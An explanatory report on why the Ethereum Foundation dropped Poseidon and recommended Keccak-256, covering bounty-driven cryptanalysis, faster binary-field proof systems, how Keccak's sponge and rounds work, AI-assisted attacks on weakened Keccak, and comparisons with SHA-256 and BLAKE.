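To find out whether Poseidon was suitable for this role, the Foundation started the Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative in November 2024. A launch notice from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) listed a fund of $500,000. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) reports that the budget had passed $1.5 million by May 2026. This was the total on offer, and the Foundation has not published how much it paid out. Khovratovich helped to run the initiative, but Poseidon's designers took no part in decisions on grants and bounties.

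Most of the bounties asked researchers to find an input that has zeros in certain places and produces an output with zeros in the same places. Cryptographers use this standard test problem to estimate how hard it would be to find a collision or a preimage, although a solution is neither. The table compares the full functions with the strongest weakened versions that researchers solved for the bounties or reached in later published work.

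| Version of Poseidon | Rounds in the full function | Rounds reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255-bit prime, three numbers | 8 full, 57 partial | 9 partial | December 2024 |
| KoalaBear, 16 numbers | 8 full, 20 partial | 6 full, 8 partial | May 2026 |
| KoalaBear, 24 numbers | 8 full, 23 partial | 6 full, 14 partial | October 2026 |
| KoalaBear, 24 numbers | 8 full, 23 partial | 5 full, 23 partial | October 2026 |

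The first two rows come from Khovratovich's account. Nobody claimed the bounties for 11 or 16 partial rounds on the 255-bit version before they closed in December 2025. A French team solved several of the easier challenges (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2026, *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances*). The 2025 programme had ten successful claims, worth $69,000 in total.

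The last two rows come from *How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026). Its longest attack covers 28 of 31 rounds but only about two-thirds of the powers (143 of 215), because the three missing rounds are all full ones, with 24 powers each.

In January 2026 the Foundation announced a $1 million Poseidon Prize (Inabinet, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation Charts Post-Quantum Future, Announces $1M Prize*). This appears to be the $992,000 collision prize in Khovratovich's accounts. That prize used the original Poseidon with all its rounds. Researchers had to find two inputs whose outputs agreed in three to seven numbers, and the reward rose with the number of matches, from $32,000 to $512,000. Somebody claimed the lowest reward on 6 April.

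The first reward claim does not show a weakness in Poseidon. Three KoalaBear numbers hold about 93 bits, so finding a match would take only about 2^46.5 attempts, or 100 trillion, even with a perfect hash function. Matching four numbers would take about 46,000 times as many attempts. As of May, nobody had claimed the reward for four numbers.

### What the attacks changed

Poseidon2 fared worse than the original Poseidon. It is faster partly because it uses a simpler matrix, and in February 2026 *Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, 2026) showed that attackers could exploit this. For one recommended version, the paper's collision attack needed 2^106 times less computation than the best earlier algebraic one, though the version still met its claimed 128-bit security. The paper also identified cases where reversing Poseidon2 was easier than solving the standard test problem, so results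 on that problem could overstate its security.

The Foundation's researchers discarded Poseidon2 for lean Ethereum and went back to the original Poseidon. Rodríguez García (2026), in *Round skips for Poseidon*, gave this line of attack as the main reason and considered the original's type of matrix a secure choice. Merz and Rodríguez García also thought Poseidon2 could be repaired without making it slower.

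That month, somebody complained that the rival networks Solana, Starknet and Stellar offered smart contracts a built-in Poseidon operation and Ethereum did not. Buterin responded by citing problems with Poseidon2. He argued that if Ethereum added an operation and later had to change versions, every new client would still have to include the old one, even though nobody used it. This caution made it easier to drop Poseidon later, because no live part of Ethereum depended on it.

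Two results from the summer reached all 28 rounds of the 16-number version, but only with matrices the researchers had built for the purpose. Vitto (2026), in *Slipway*, solved the test problem, and Jo (2026), in *Midpoint Reset*, found a complete collision. Both matrices passed the designers' checks, so someone free to choose the matrix could have hidden a weakness in it. Neither result breaks Poseidon with its standard matrix. Jo sent the collision to the initiative on 31 July, and the Foundation paused the collision prize the next day, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

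In June, Sanso and Vitto (2026) had written in *Top Gun* that the security of the recommended versions "remains intact". Antonio Sanso was one of the initiative's organisers, but work from outside the Foundation reached similar conclusions. In *Poseidon and Neptune*, Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger (2025) supported the overall security of Poseidon and Poseidon2 against the algebraic attacks they studied, although two of the three had helped design Poseidon. Ivezic reports that a separate project linked to Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found no sign of weakness in the versions that matter most in practice.

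The harder problem was predicting how much the attacks might improve. In its call for grants, the Foundation described existing estimates as very imprecise. For a weakened 16-round version, Bhati and colleagues reduced the estimated work in one stage of an attack from about 2^560 operations to about 2^121. Neither computation is feasible, but such a large correction gives little confidence in similar estimates for the full function.

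AI had made less progress against Poseidon than this might suggest. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in several schemes in July, it improved attacks on Poseidon by less than tenfold at best, or just over three bits of security. Its improvement against SHA-1, an older hash with very little algebraic structure, was also less than tenfold. This limited evidence does not suggest that Poseidon is unusually vulnerable to AI.

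### The August reversal

On 13 August 2026, Drake announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum's base layer and would turn to an established hash from the SHA or BLAKE families. He described the work on Poseidon as an eight-year detour that had cost an eight-figure sum. COIN360 reported that he attributed the change to progress in SNARKs, not to a break in Poseidon, and that he did not tell existing users to migrate. *Weekly Project Updates*, a newsletter summary, named SHA2 and BLAKE2s as examples. The Foundation had not yet settled on a function, and it recommended Keccak-256 three months later.

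Drake's explanation was that researchers had been looking for SNARK-friendly hashes when they needed hash-friendly SNARKs. The new systems use binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0. Adding two bits is therefore the same as XORing them, so the prover no longer needs the multiplication in a + b − 2ab. It can also pack many bits into one larger number.

In 2025, Benjamin Diamond and Jim Posen presented Binius, a system that showed this could work in practice. Its successor, Binius64, was the fastest of the family until Benedikt Bünz, Ron Rothblum and William Wang released Flock in summer 2026. On one core of an Apple M4 Max, Flock proved 82,100 runs per second of BLAKE3's scrambling function, 42,100 of SHA-256's, or 30,700 of Keccak's. It was more than nine times faster than Binius64 on SHA-256 and about 14 times faster on BLAKE3.

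Flock proved more than 660,000 BLAKE3 runs a second on ten cores. In January, leanVM proved 560,000 Poseidon2 hashes a second on the same type of computer. The two tests used different proof systems, but each run handled about the same amount of data, 64 bytes for BLAKE3 and 62 for Poseidon2. If Keccak gained as much from the extra cores as BLAKE3 did, it would reach about 250,000 runs a second, which is also above Buterin's estimate of what Ethereum needs.

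Other proof systems in use that year were much slower with ordinary hashes. In April, a developer known as remix7531 timed how long RISC Zero, a general-purpose proof system, took to prove that one SLH-DSA signature using SHA-256 was valid. The proof took more than 14 minutes on a laptop processor and about four seconds on a high-end graphics card (*Benchmarking SLH-DSA STARK Aggregation*, 2026).

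Drake's announcement gave a figure of about a million ordinary hashes a second on a laptop, which was higher than Flock's. The increase came from SNARK.fast, a project that uses AI to rewrite proving code so that it runs faster. Its best result by mid-August was 1.8 million BLAKE3 runs a second. AI therefore contributed directly to the decision by removing much of the speed advantage that had justified Poseidon.

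Rothblum also argued that ordinary hashes leave developers free to change the proof system later, because these hashes work the same way whether or not anyone proves them. Poseidon is efficient only in a proof system that uses the right prime, so developers who choose it also commit to that prime. Rothblum had an interest in the outcome as one of Flock's creators, but also sat on the Poseidon initiative's advisory board.

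### The case for keeping Poseidon

Poseidon worked as its designers intended. It brought leanVM past its speed target, and the full function survived almost two years of well-funded attacks. Its defenders can fairly argue that the Foundation paid for this scrutiny and then dropped the design before the programme was due to finish in December 2026.

They could also point to Buterin's warning only months earlier, in early 2026, that giving up Poseidon could make proofs much less efficient for combining signatures and for proving the contents of Ethereum's state, according to COINTURK NEWS. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin lays out a two-part plan to overhaul Ethereum's execution layer* reported that he wanted to replace Keccak in the state tree with BLAKE3 or a version of Poseidon, which he estimated could make proving 3 to 100 times more efficient.

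Flock and SNARK.fast weaken this argument but don't fully answer it. Flock's developers call it a prototype and advise against using it in production. It can prove large batches of the same hash calculation, including hash chains and tree paths, but it is not a general-purpose machine like leanVM and would need further development to combine complete signatures. leanVM's early results show how large the gap can be between raw hashing speed and signatures per second.

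New proof systems can also contain serious bugs. In March 2026 the security firm OtterSec found the same type of flaw in six of them, including Binius64. Dropping Poseidon would mean relying on proving software that is even younger than the hash function it lets Ethereum avoid. But a bug in that software would be easier to fix than a weakness in the hash function, because not every validator would have to register a new key.

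Ethereum's base layer also had less reason to keep Poseidon than a rollup that already uses it. The base layer had no deployed Poseidon software to replace, and it already relied on Keccak-256 and SHA-256. Keeping Poseidon would have meant trusting an additional hash function for a speed advantage that was disappearing. A rollup that already uses Poseidon would have to rebuild working software to switch, despite there being no known break, and Drake did not ask rollups to do so in his announcement.

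## How Keccak-256 works and how it has withstood attack

Keccak-256 is eleven years older than Poseidon, which reduces hashing to a short list of equations. Keccak-256's designers had almost the opposite aim. It mixes individual bits so thoroughly that the result should have no short description. Cryptographers have attacked weakened versions of it since 2008. Their best collision attacks reach 6 of its 24 rounds, and in autumn 2026 AI greatly reduced the computation needed for some of those attacks.

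### The sponge

Keccak-256 keeps a block of 1,600 bits called the state, which starts as all zeros. It reads the input 1,088 bits (136 bytes) at a time. It XORs each piece into the first 1,088 bits of the state, then scrambles all 1,600 bits. After the last piece, the first 256 bits of the state are the hash. Cryptographers call this construction a sponge because it absorbs data and then squeezes out a result.

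The 1,088 bits that take in data are called the rate, and the other 512 are called the capacity. Keccak never writes input directly to the capacity or reads output directly from it, but the scrambling mixes the two parts. In every fixed-length version of Keccak, the capacity is twice as long as the fingerprint (Song, 2021, *Cryptanalysis of Keccak*).

The capacity matters because the scrambling is public and easy to undo. It is a permutation, meaning that no two states lead to the same result, so anyone who knows all 1,600 final bits can run it backwards. A fingerprint reveals only 256 of those bits. An attacker could guess the other 1,344 and run the permutation backwards, but would almost always reach an impossible starting point. In a one-block message, for example, the capacity must start as 512 zeros, which a random guess would produce about once in 2^512 attempts. Hashing one message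 after another until a fingerprint matches would be far quicker, but would still take about 2^256 attempts.

A sponge's capacity also limits its security to about 2^(c/2) steps for a capacity of c bits, even with an ideal permutation. For Keccak-256 this limit is 2^256, which is high enough that the length of the fingerprint determines its security against collisions. Some of the weakened versions that researchers attack have a capacity of only 160 bits.

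Longer inputs need more runs of the permutation. A 300-byte message, for example, takes three. Most of the hashing in Ethereum's signature design needs only one run because the inputs are short, such as the two 32-byte fingerprints that a Merkle tree joins.

### The five steps of a round

The permutation repeats the same round 24 times. It treats the state as a 5 × 5 grid of lanes, each 64 bits long, which suits processors that handle 64 bits in one instruction. A round has five steps, named after Greek letters:

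1. Theta mixes columns. A column consists of the five bits at the same position in the five lanes of one grid column. Theta flips a bit if two particular neighbouring columns contain an odd number of 1s between them. Changing one bit before this step changes 11 bits after it.
2. Rho rotates each lane by its own fixed distance. Bits that drop off one end return at the other.
3. Pi moves the lanes to new places in the grid.
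4. Chi works on rows of five bits, one from each lane in a grid row. It flips a bit if the next bit is 0 and the one after that is 1, continuing from the start of the row when it reaches the end. The row 10100 becomes 00110.
5. Iota XORs a constant into one lane. The constant varies from round to round.

Chi is the only step that does more than XOR bits or move them around. Without it, every bit of the fingerprint would be an XOR of input bits and known constants, and an attacker could easily find a matching input by solving linear equations. Iota changes only a few bits, but without it a state of all zeros would still be all zeros after 24 rounds.

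### From "hello" to a fingerprint

The word "hello" is five bytes, 68 65 6c 6c 6f in hexadecimal. Keccak-256 needs a 136-byte block, so it adds the byte 01, then 129 zero bytes, then the byte 80. The 01 marks the end of the message, so a message that ends in zeros cannot produce the same block.

The padded message fills 17 of the 25 lanes, but 15 of those contain only zeros. Only 23 of the 1,600 bits are 1. The first theta step raises that number to 253. Rho and pi move these bits without changing their number, chi flips some of them, and iota flips a single bit in the first round. After 23 more rounds, about half the bits are 1, and their pattern has no visible connection with the word. The first four lanes are the 32-byte fingerprint, which begins 1c8aff95.

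### The SHA-3 competition

NIST opened a public competition for a new hash function in 2007, after researchers found collisions in MD5 and a serious weakness in SHA-1. The SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, resembles SHA-1. Keccak Team's *News archives 2025* (2025) describes the aim as having an alternative ready in case SHA-2 failed too. Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche submitted Keccak in 2008.

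NIST received 64 submissions, according to Khovratovich. It admitted 51 to the first round and 14 to the second, then chose five finalists. Published attacks eliminated dozens of candidates, some within months. Competitors had reason to look for faults in one another's designs, so Keccak faced motivated attackers before anyone relied on it. During the competition, Keccak's designers raised the number of rounds from 18 to 24 as a precaution, because researchers had shown that 16 rounds of the permutation differed from an ideal one. Detecting the difference would have taken an impossible amount of work. NIST named Keccak the winner in October 2012.

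Before publishing the standard in August 2015, NIST added two fixed bits to the end of every message for the fixed-length SHA-3 functions and four for the SHAKE functions, which produce output of any length. The two kinds of function therefore never process the same padded input. Ethereum had gone live a few days earlier with the competition version, and its developers kept it.

The first byte of padding is 01 in Keccak-256 and 06 in SHA3-256. The permutation, rate and capacity are the same, but this difference in padding changes the whole output. The SHA3-256 fingerprint of "hello" begins 3338be69. Neither version has a known security advantage, and research on one almost always applies to the other. The names have caused confusion, partly because Ethereum's developers long called their built-in Keccak-256 instruction SHA3.

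### Guessing, with and without a quantum computer

Brute force can break even a perfect 256-bit hash function, but it takes about 2^128 attempts to find a collision and 2^256 to find a preimage. A machine testing 10^21 inputs a second would need about 11 billion years to find a collision and 2^128 times as long to find a preimage.

In 1996, Lov Grover published a quantum search method that needs about the square root of the usual number of attempts. It would reduce a preimage search from 2^256 attempts to about 2^128 steps. This gain is much smaller than Shor's algorithm offers against elliptic curves, and doubling the fingerprint's length would cancel it.

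A quantum search also takes much more work than the number of steps suggests, because each step has to run Keccak as a quantum computation. Keccak Team's *Third-party cryptanalysis*, a list of outside research kept by the designers, includes a 2016 estimate by Matthew Amy and five colleagues that a preimage search on SHA3-256 would take 2^166 logical-qubit-cycles. One logical-qubit-cycle is one error-corrected qubit running for one cycle.

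Time is an even bigger obstacle. The steps of a Grover search must run one after another, so 2^128 steps of a billionth of a second each would take about 10^22 years. Splitting the search among a million quantum computers would make it only a thousand times faster, whereas a million ordinary computers make an ordinary search a million times faster.

In 1997 Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp proposed a quantum method for finding collisions in about 2^85 steps. It also needs a table of about 2^85 fingerprints that the quantum computer can search, which would take up more than 10^27 bytes. In 2009 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein pointed out that anyone who could build that much hardware would do better with ordinary processors. If 2^85 processors shared the usual 2^128 attempts, each would make about 2^43, which takes a few hours at a billion attempts a second. At a billion steps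 a second, the quantum method would take about a billion years.

A later quantum method from 2017 uses far less memory but takes about 2^102 steps, or more than 100 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Quantum computers therefore reduce the theoretical security of a 256-bit hash, but they don't make either kind of attack practical.

### The published attacks

These figures hold only if Keccak has no weakness of its own. Researchers look for such weaknesses by attacking versions with fewer rounds, and sometimes with a smaller state or capacity.

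Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest* has set many of these targets since June 2011. It uses versions of Keccak with a capacity of 160 bits and states of 200 to 1,600 bits. Contestants look for a collision in 160 bits of output or a preimage for 80 bits, either of which takes about 2^80 attempts by guessing. They may choose which consecutive rounds to attack. The prize for a solution is €10 for each round in the challenge.

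In the table below, most results up to 2022 come from the designers' list, and the 2010 figure comes from a catalogue kept by TU Graz, an Austrian university. The 2025 result on Keccak-256 comes from *Practical Preimage Attacks on 3-Round Keccak-256* (Lin, He and Yu, 2025). The contest results come from the Keccak Team and, for the last two rows, from *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). "Practical" means that researchers produced a real example.

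| Year | Version | Result | Rounds, out of 24 in Keccak-256 | Cost in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Keccak with 512-bit output | Second preimage | 8 | 2^511.5 |
| 2011 | Keccak-256 | Collision | 2 | 2^33 |
| 2012 | Keccak-256 | Collision | 4 | Practical |
| 2013 | Keccak-256 | Collision | 5 | 2^115 |
| 2017 | Contest, 1,600-bit state | Collision | 6 | 2^50 |
| 2019 | Keccak-256 | Preimage | 3 | 2^81 |
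| 2020 | SHA3-256 | Collision | 5 | Practical |
| 2021 | Keccak-256 | Preimage | 4 | 2^214 |
| 2022 | SHAKE128 | Collision | 6 | 2^123.5 |
| 2022 | SHA3-256 | Collision with a quantum computer | 6 | 2^102.65 |
| 2025 | Keccak-256 | Preimage | 3 | 2^57.2 |
| 2025 | Contest, 800-bit state | Preimage | 5 | 2^61 |
| 2026 | Contest, 400-bit state | Collision | 6 | 2^58 |
| 2026 | Contest, 800-bit state | Collision | 6 | 2^49.5 |
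| 2026 | Contest, 1,600-bit state | Collision | 6 | 2^38.5 |

The eight-round result is the least significant, although it looks like the strongest. It reduces the work of finding a second preimage from 2^512 steps by a factor of only about 1.4, and it needs 2^508 bits of memory. By 2014, similar attacks covered eight rounds of Keccak-256 and nine of the 512-bit version, also with very small savings.

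Researchers have made more progress on collisions. In 2013 a five-round collision would have taken 2^115 steps, and by 2020 researchers could produce one. The 2022 attack on SHAKE128 was the first to reach six rounds of a standard version, but it needs 2^123.5 steps, compared with 2^128 by guessing. The six-round attack on SHA3-256 needs a quantum computer and takes about as many steps as the general quantum method from 2017. Nobody has published a six-round collision attack on SHA3-256 that runs on ordinary computers.

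Preimages are harder to find. For three rounds of Keccak-256, the best attack took 2^81 steps in 2019, 2^65 in 2021 and 2^57.2 in 2025, when Lin and colleagues confirmed their attack with a real example. For four rounds, the best attack still takes 2^214 steps. That one extra round multiplies the work by about 2^157, so a margin of many rounds can add far more security than the number of rounds suggests. Even the contest's small preimages take heavy computation to find. The first five-round solution, in October 2025, took about a week on 3,000 core groups of a Sunway supercomputer.

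This difference matters for Ethereum because its uses of the hash depend on different properties. Forging a step in a validator's hash chain is closer to finding a preimage. Blob commitments and the fingerprints of Ethereum's state also need protection from collisions. If attacks on Keccak keep improving in the same order, the commitments would be in danger before the signatures.

Another type of result, called a distinguisher, shows only that a function behaves differently from an ideal one. In 2020 researchers published a distinguisher for nine rounds of SHAKE128 that takes 2^64 steps. For the bare permutation, distinguishers cover all 24 rounds, but they take around 2^1575 steps, far more than finding a collision or preimage by guessing. These full-round distinguishers are a reason not to call the permutation ideal, but an attacker cannot use them against the hash function.

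### Whether 24 rounds are too many

The strongest collision attacks reach 6 of Keccak's 24 rounds, which leaves a margin of 18 rounds against collisions. Keccak's designers, the Keccak Team, think that is more than necessary. They wrote in 2025 that 24 rounds had felt like too many even during the SHA-3 competition, but that they had wanted a candidate able to withstand any attack they could foresee.

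Keccak's designers have since created two families of functions, TurboSHAKE and KangarooTwelve, that use the same permutation with 12 rounds. KangarooTwelve dates from 2016, and both became part of an internet specification, RFC 9861, in October 2025. TurboSHAKE is twice as fast as SHAKE, and KangarooTwelve is faster still on long inputs because it can process several parts at once. The designers left the round itself unchanged so that earlier research would still apply and cryptographers, whose time they consider scarce, would not have to start again.

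The case for 12 rounds rests on an unusually large body of research. According to the team, researchers have published more papers on attacking Keccak than on attacking any other unbroken hash function. The team is promoting its own designs, and a count of papers measures attention more reliably than it measures security. But the attack record also supports 12 rounds, since no published collision attack has reached more than six.

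The Ethereum Foundation values the extra rounds for their safety margin. According to Danga, it said it wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a margin so wide that only completely new cryptanalysis could break the hash. Evidence from known attacks can justify removing rounds only if future attacks resemble them. A network that expects AI to find new kinds of attack, and cannot easily replace its hash function, has more reason than most to keep all 24 rounds. A 12-round version would roughly halve the scrambling work, both in ordinary use and inside proofs, but Ethereum would have to add it to its software.

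### What AI has done to Keccak

The Foundation said in its recommendation that AI-assisted attacks had not affected Keccak-256 so far. This is true of the full function, but some of the best-known AI research was on other schemes. For example, the two attacks that Anthropic announced in July were on HAWK and a weakened version of AES.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, tests AI models on 191 tasks, each based on a real cryptographic scheme. It includes 50 losing entries from the SHA-3 competition but not Keccak, the winner. Each of the five models tested broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes already known to have practical attacks, as well as between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes for which Fluri and colleagues had found no published practical attack. Two models independently discovered a way to recover the secret key of SpoC, a lightweight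 encryption scheme. AI can evidently do original cryptanalysis, but the benchmark doesn't show how Keccak would have fared.

The direct evidence appeared on 20 November, four days before the Foundation's recommendation. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had set teams of AI agents to attack weakened versions of Keccak and AES. The agents did the mathematics and wrote the software, while the researchers chose the targets, provided the computers and occasionally stepped in.

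The agents solved a six-round collision challenge that had been open since the contest began in 2011. For the contest version with a 1,600-bit state, they also reduced the work needed to find a six-round collision from about 2^50 steps to 2^38.5, roughly 3,000 times fewer, and found an example in under two minutes. Using the AI models for all 13 published results on Keccak and AES cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the attacks.

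At one point the agents concluded that they could not solve the unsolved challenge. A researcher then told them that somebody had already solved it, although no public solution existed, and they found a new approach. A model's failure to find an attack can therefore result from how it was working or what it had read, as well as from the strength of its target.

Liu and colleagues say that their results measure Keccak's security margin and do not imply any weakness in the full 24 rounds. The Keccak Team announced five new contest solutions from the same few weeks, two by Liu's group and three by Stefan Kölbl of Google. The team doesn't say whether Kölbl used AI. None of the five went beyond six rounds, which the contest's best collision had already reached in 2017 (Keccak Team, *First 6-round collision challenge solved*). AI has greatly reduced the work needed to attack six rounds, but it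 has not extended the attacks to seven.

The absence of a stronger attack is only modest evidence that AI cannot find one. Cryptographers have had 18 years to study Keccak, but public attempts with capable AI agents have covered only a few months on a small budget. Less than $1,000 of model use produced these improvements, and nobody knows what a thousand times as much would achieve. Failed attempts also tend to go unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how hard AI companies have tried. Liu and colleagues add that safety filters on commercial models often interrupted their research, so some other attempts may have ended before testing much.

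Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the BLAKE hash functions, is confident that language models will not find a practical collision in SHA-3. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he argues that the sponge construction is sound and that repeated mixing leaves no mathematical structure to reason about. He also thinks that nearly all attacks on such functions are variations on differential cryptanalysis, a method researchers have already explored extensively.

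Aumasson wrote this in July, before the new Keccak results. They contradict his expectation that the need to design and interpret experiments would make the task harder for AI, since the agents ran such experiments around the clock. But they support his larger point. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents found new techniques within existing types of attack and did not invent a new type, which would probably be needed to go from 6 rounds to 24.

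## How the five candidates compared

The Ethereum Foundation gave more weight to published cryptanalysis and security margin than to speed. Cryptured reports that this was possible because faster proof systems had made established hashes practical for combining signatures. Only Keccak-256 and SHA-256 have both a long public record and a major role in Ethereum today, so the choice was mainly between those two. BLAKE3 is faster to prove than either and would be the best choice if speed came first.

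In the table, most of the BLAKE2 figures are for BLAKE2s, one version of it, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint. The Poseidon column describes the 16-number version.

| | Keccak-256 | SHA-256 | BLAKE2 | BLAKE3 | Poseidon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 2008 | 2001 | 2012 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Rounds | 24 | 64 | 10 | 7 | 28 |
| Rounds that attacks reach | 6 (collision), 8 (second preimage) | 31 (collision), 45 (preimage) | 2.75 (preimage) | Little published work | 14 (test problem) |
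| Bytes taken in per run | 136 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 62 |
| Speed on ordinary processors | 6.6 cycles per byte | Faster than Keccak-256 | 4.9 cycles per byte | Very fast on long inputs | Slowest |
| Runs proved per second | 30,700 | 42,100 | No figure | 82,100 | 560,000 (Poseidon2, all cores) |
| Use in Ethereum | Addresses, execution-layer state | Consensus-layer records | One operation for smart contracts | None | None |

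*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) measured the proving speeds for Keccak, SHA-256 and BLAKE3 on one core of an Apple M4 Max. The Poseidon2 figure comes from leanVM, which used the whole processor and a different proof system, so it isn't directly comparable.

The BLAKE2s figure for ordinary processors comes from bench.cr.yp.to's public benchmark results for the computer *amd64 freshwrap,little*. The Keccak figure, for the version with a 512-bit capacity that Ethereum uses, comes from the same site's results for a different computer, *amd64 meteor,tiny*. For functions that ran on both computers, each function's results differed by only a few percent between the two.

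Danga reports that Keccak-256 is also slower than SHA-256 on ordinary processors. The Keccak Team calls this a recurring complaint about SHA-3 and attributes it to the large safety margin. Special processor instructions for SHA-256 probably explain much of the difference. Rothblum compares the time needed to prove each function with the time needed to run it without such instructions. His figures imply that one M4 Max core can run SHA-256's scrambling function about 7.2 million times a second and Keccak's about 7.5 million times. Each Keccak run also takes in more than twice as much data.

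### What the November speeds mean for signatures

The Foundation's researchers said that leanVM could prove more than 500,000 runs per second of Keccak-f, the 24-round permutation, on their analysis's target hardware, which Danga does not name. For BLAKE3, the figure was about 2.2 million runs of its compression function, which does the same job, on a machine with 16 vCPUs (virtual processors, each usually a share of one core in a rented server).

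BLAKE3 is about 4.4 times as fast to prove as Keccak in runs per second. But a Keccak run takes in up to 136 bytes and a BLAKE3 run only 64. For long inputs, BLAKE3 therefore handles about 141 million bytes a second and Keccak about 68 million, which makes BLAKE3 about twice as fast. On the M4 Max core, where the hardware is known to be the same, BLAKE3 was 2.7 times as fast in runs but only about 26% faster in bytes.

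Signatures use short inputs, so the number of runs matters more than the number of bytes. Rothblum estimates that checking one validator signature takes about 160 hashes. If each hash takes one run, the November speeds allow 3,125 signatures a second with Keccak and 13,750 with BLAKE3. Ivezic estimates a load of roughly 28,000 votes per 12-second slot. The hashing alone would take about nine seconds with Keccak and two with BLAKE3.

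BLAKE3 would lose some of this lead in the validators' Merkle trees. Two 32-byte fingerprints already fill its 64-byte input, but the signature design adds a 20-byte random value to every hash. Unless the designers supply that value in another way, each of the 32 hashes on the tree path needs a second BLAKE3 run, while Keccak needs only one. The BLAKE3 rate would then fall to about 11,500 signatures a second, still 3.7 times the Keccak rate.

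These are upper limits because a proof must also cover the rest of the signature check. In January, leanVM handled only about a sixth as many signatures with Poseidon2 as its hashing speed alone would have allowed. If the Keccak figure also measures only hashing and the rate drops by the same proportion, one computer would handle about 500 signatures a second, and five would have to share the votes in a slot. Better software could reduce the number of computers needed, as it did for the Poseidon version.

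### SHA-256, the closest rival

SHA-256 is seven years older than Keccak, protects Bitcoin and much of the internet, and is already in every Ethereum node. The main argument against it is that attacks on weakened versions have reached a larger share of its rounds than of Keccak's.

Some press coverage of the recommendation referred to attacks on "more than half" of SHA-256's protection. This is misleading. SHA-256 has not lost half its security, and the best published way to find a collision in the full function still takes about 2^128 attempts. The phrase makes sense only as a count of rounds, and even then it depends on the type of attack:

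- In 2024, Yingxin Li and four colleagues produced a real collision for 31 of the 64 rounds, or 48%.
- In another 2024 paper, Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang found a collision for 39 rounds, or 61%, but only by choosing the function's starting value. In real use that value is fixed.
- In 2012, Dmitry Khovratovich, Christian Rechberger and Alexandra Savelieva published a preimage attack on 45 rounds, or 70%. It takes about 2^255.5 steps, compared with 2^256 by guessing.

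For Keccak, the comparable shares are 25% for collisions and 33% for the eight-round attacks that barely beat guessing. Keccak does lead, but the percentages don't measure how hard it would be to attack more rounds. A SHA-256 round also does much less than a Keccak round. It computes only two new 32-bit words and shifts the other six along, so replacing the whole 256-bit state takes four rounds, whereas a Keccak round changes bits throughout its 1,600-bit state.

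Progress against SHA-256 has also been slow. Before the 31-round collision, the longest actual collision covered 28 rounds and dated from 2013. If attacks continue to improve at that pace, there is little reason to avoid SHA-256. But the Foundation worries that AI will speed them up, which would make the wider margin worth having.

Keccak has two smaller advantages. The first is that it avoids a weakness in SHA-256. Someone who knows the SHA-256 hash of a secret can often work out the hash of a longer message that begins with that secret, without learning the secret. Keccak's hidden capacity prevents this. The weakness would matter little in Ethereum's signature designs, which use inputs of fixed length, but developers elsewhere have made mistakes because of it.

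Keccak's other advantage is speed on short inputs. SHA-256 processes 64 bytes at a time, but its padding needs at least nine of them, so hashing two 32-byte fingerprints together takes two runs, as a developer notes in *Hash Function Decision*, a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub. At Flock's speeds, one core could prove about 21,000 such hashes a second with SHA-256 and 30,700 with Keccak. SHA-256 would therefore be slower at building Ethereum's trees, even though it looks faster in the table, unless the designers shortened the fingerprints.

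SHA-256 would be more convenient for organisations that must use American government standards. NIST's hash-based signature standard allows SHA-256 and SHAKE256 but not Keccak-256 with Ethereum's padding. *SPHINCS minus* presents its SHA-256 version as good news for such organisations.

### BLAKE2 and BLAKE3

The BLAKE functions descend from a finalist in the SHA-3 competition, so cryptographers studied their basic design alongside Keccak. Their designers then removed rounds to make them faster. The 256-bit BLAKE finalist had 14 rounds, while BLAKE2s has 10 and BLAKE3 has 7. zkSecurity notes that BLAKE2 is widely used, including in the libsodium software library.

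No published attack comes close to breaking BLAKE or BLAKE2. In 2015, Thomas Espitau, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Pierre Karpman found preimages for 2.75 rounds of both functions. They reached 7.5 rounds only by attacking the compression function alone and choosing its starting value. Jian Guo and four colleagues had earlier concluded that BLAKE2's security margin was only slightly smaller than BLAKE's.

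The Foundation rejected BLAKE3 because of its sparse cryptanalysis record and its seven rounds, according to Danga. A design with so few rounds needs strong evidence that attacks will stop well short of the full number, and BLAKE3 has little evidence of its own. Much of the argument for its security relies on research into BLAKE and BLAKE2, which have more rounds and handle their input differently.

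Keccak's designers once sent a count of outside research papers on each function to the mailing list for developers of Git, the version-control program. They found 35 on the permutation behind Keccak, 21 on SHA-256 and SHA-512 together, and 4 on BLAKE2. They also knew of a handful on BLAKE, but said these results did not necessarily apply to BLAKE2. The count is several years old and comes from an interested party. Git's developers still chose SHA-256 in 2018.

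BLAKE3's designers would reply that Keccak has far more rounds than it needs. One of them, Jean-Philippe Aumasson, argued in 2019 that ten would be enough. By that standard, BLAKE3 is not unusually weak, and much of Keccak's computation is unnecessary. The disagreement is about how much speed to give up for protection against attacks that nobody has yet imagined. The extra rounds are hard to justify for a file-checking program, but easier to defend for a network whose validators might all have to register new keys after a break.

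AI could weaken the argument for preferring older designs. Marin Ivezic, in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, estimates that a publishable result in cryptanalysis now takes about $100,000 and a week of an AI model's time, and expects every young design to face such tests soon. A few years of intensive AI research might give BLAKE3 a record of scrutiny that once took decades to build. But Ethereum would have to wait for that research, which might also reveal a problem.

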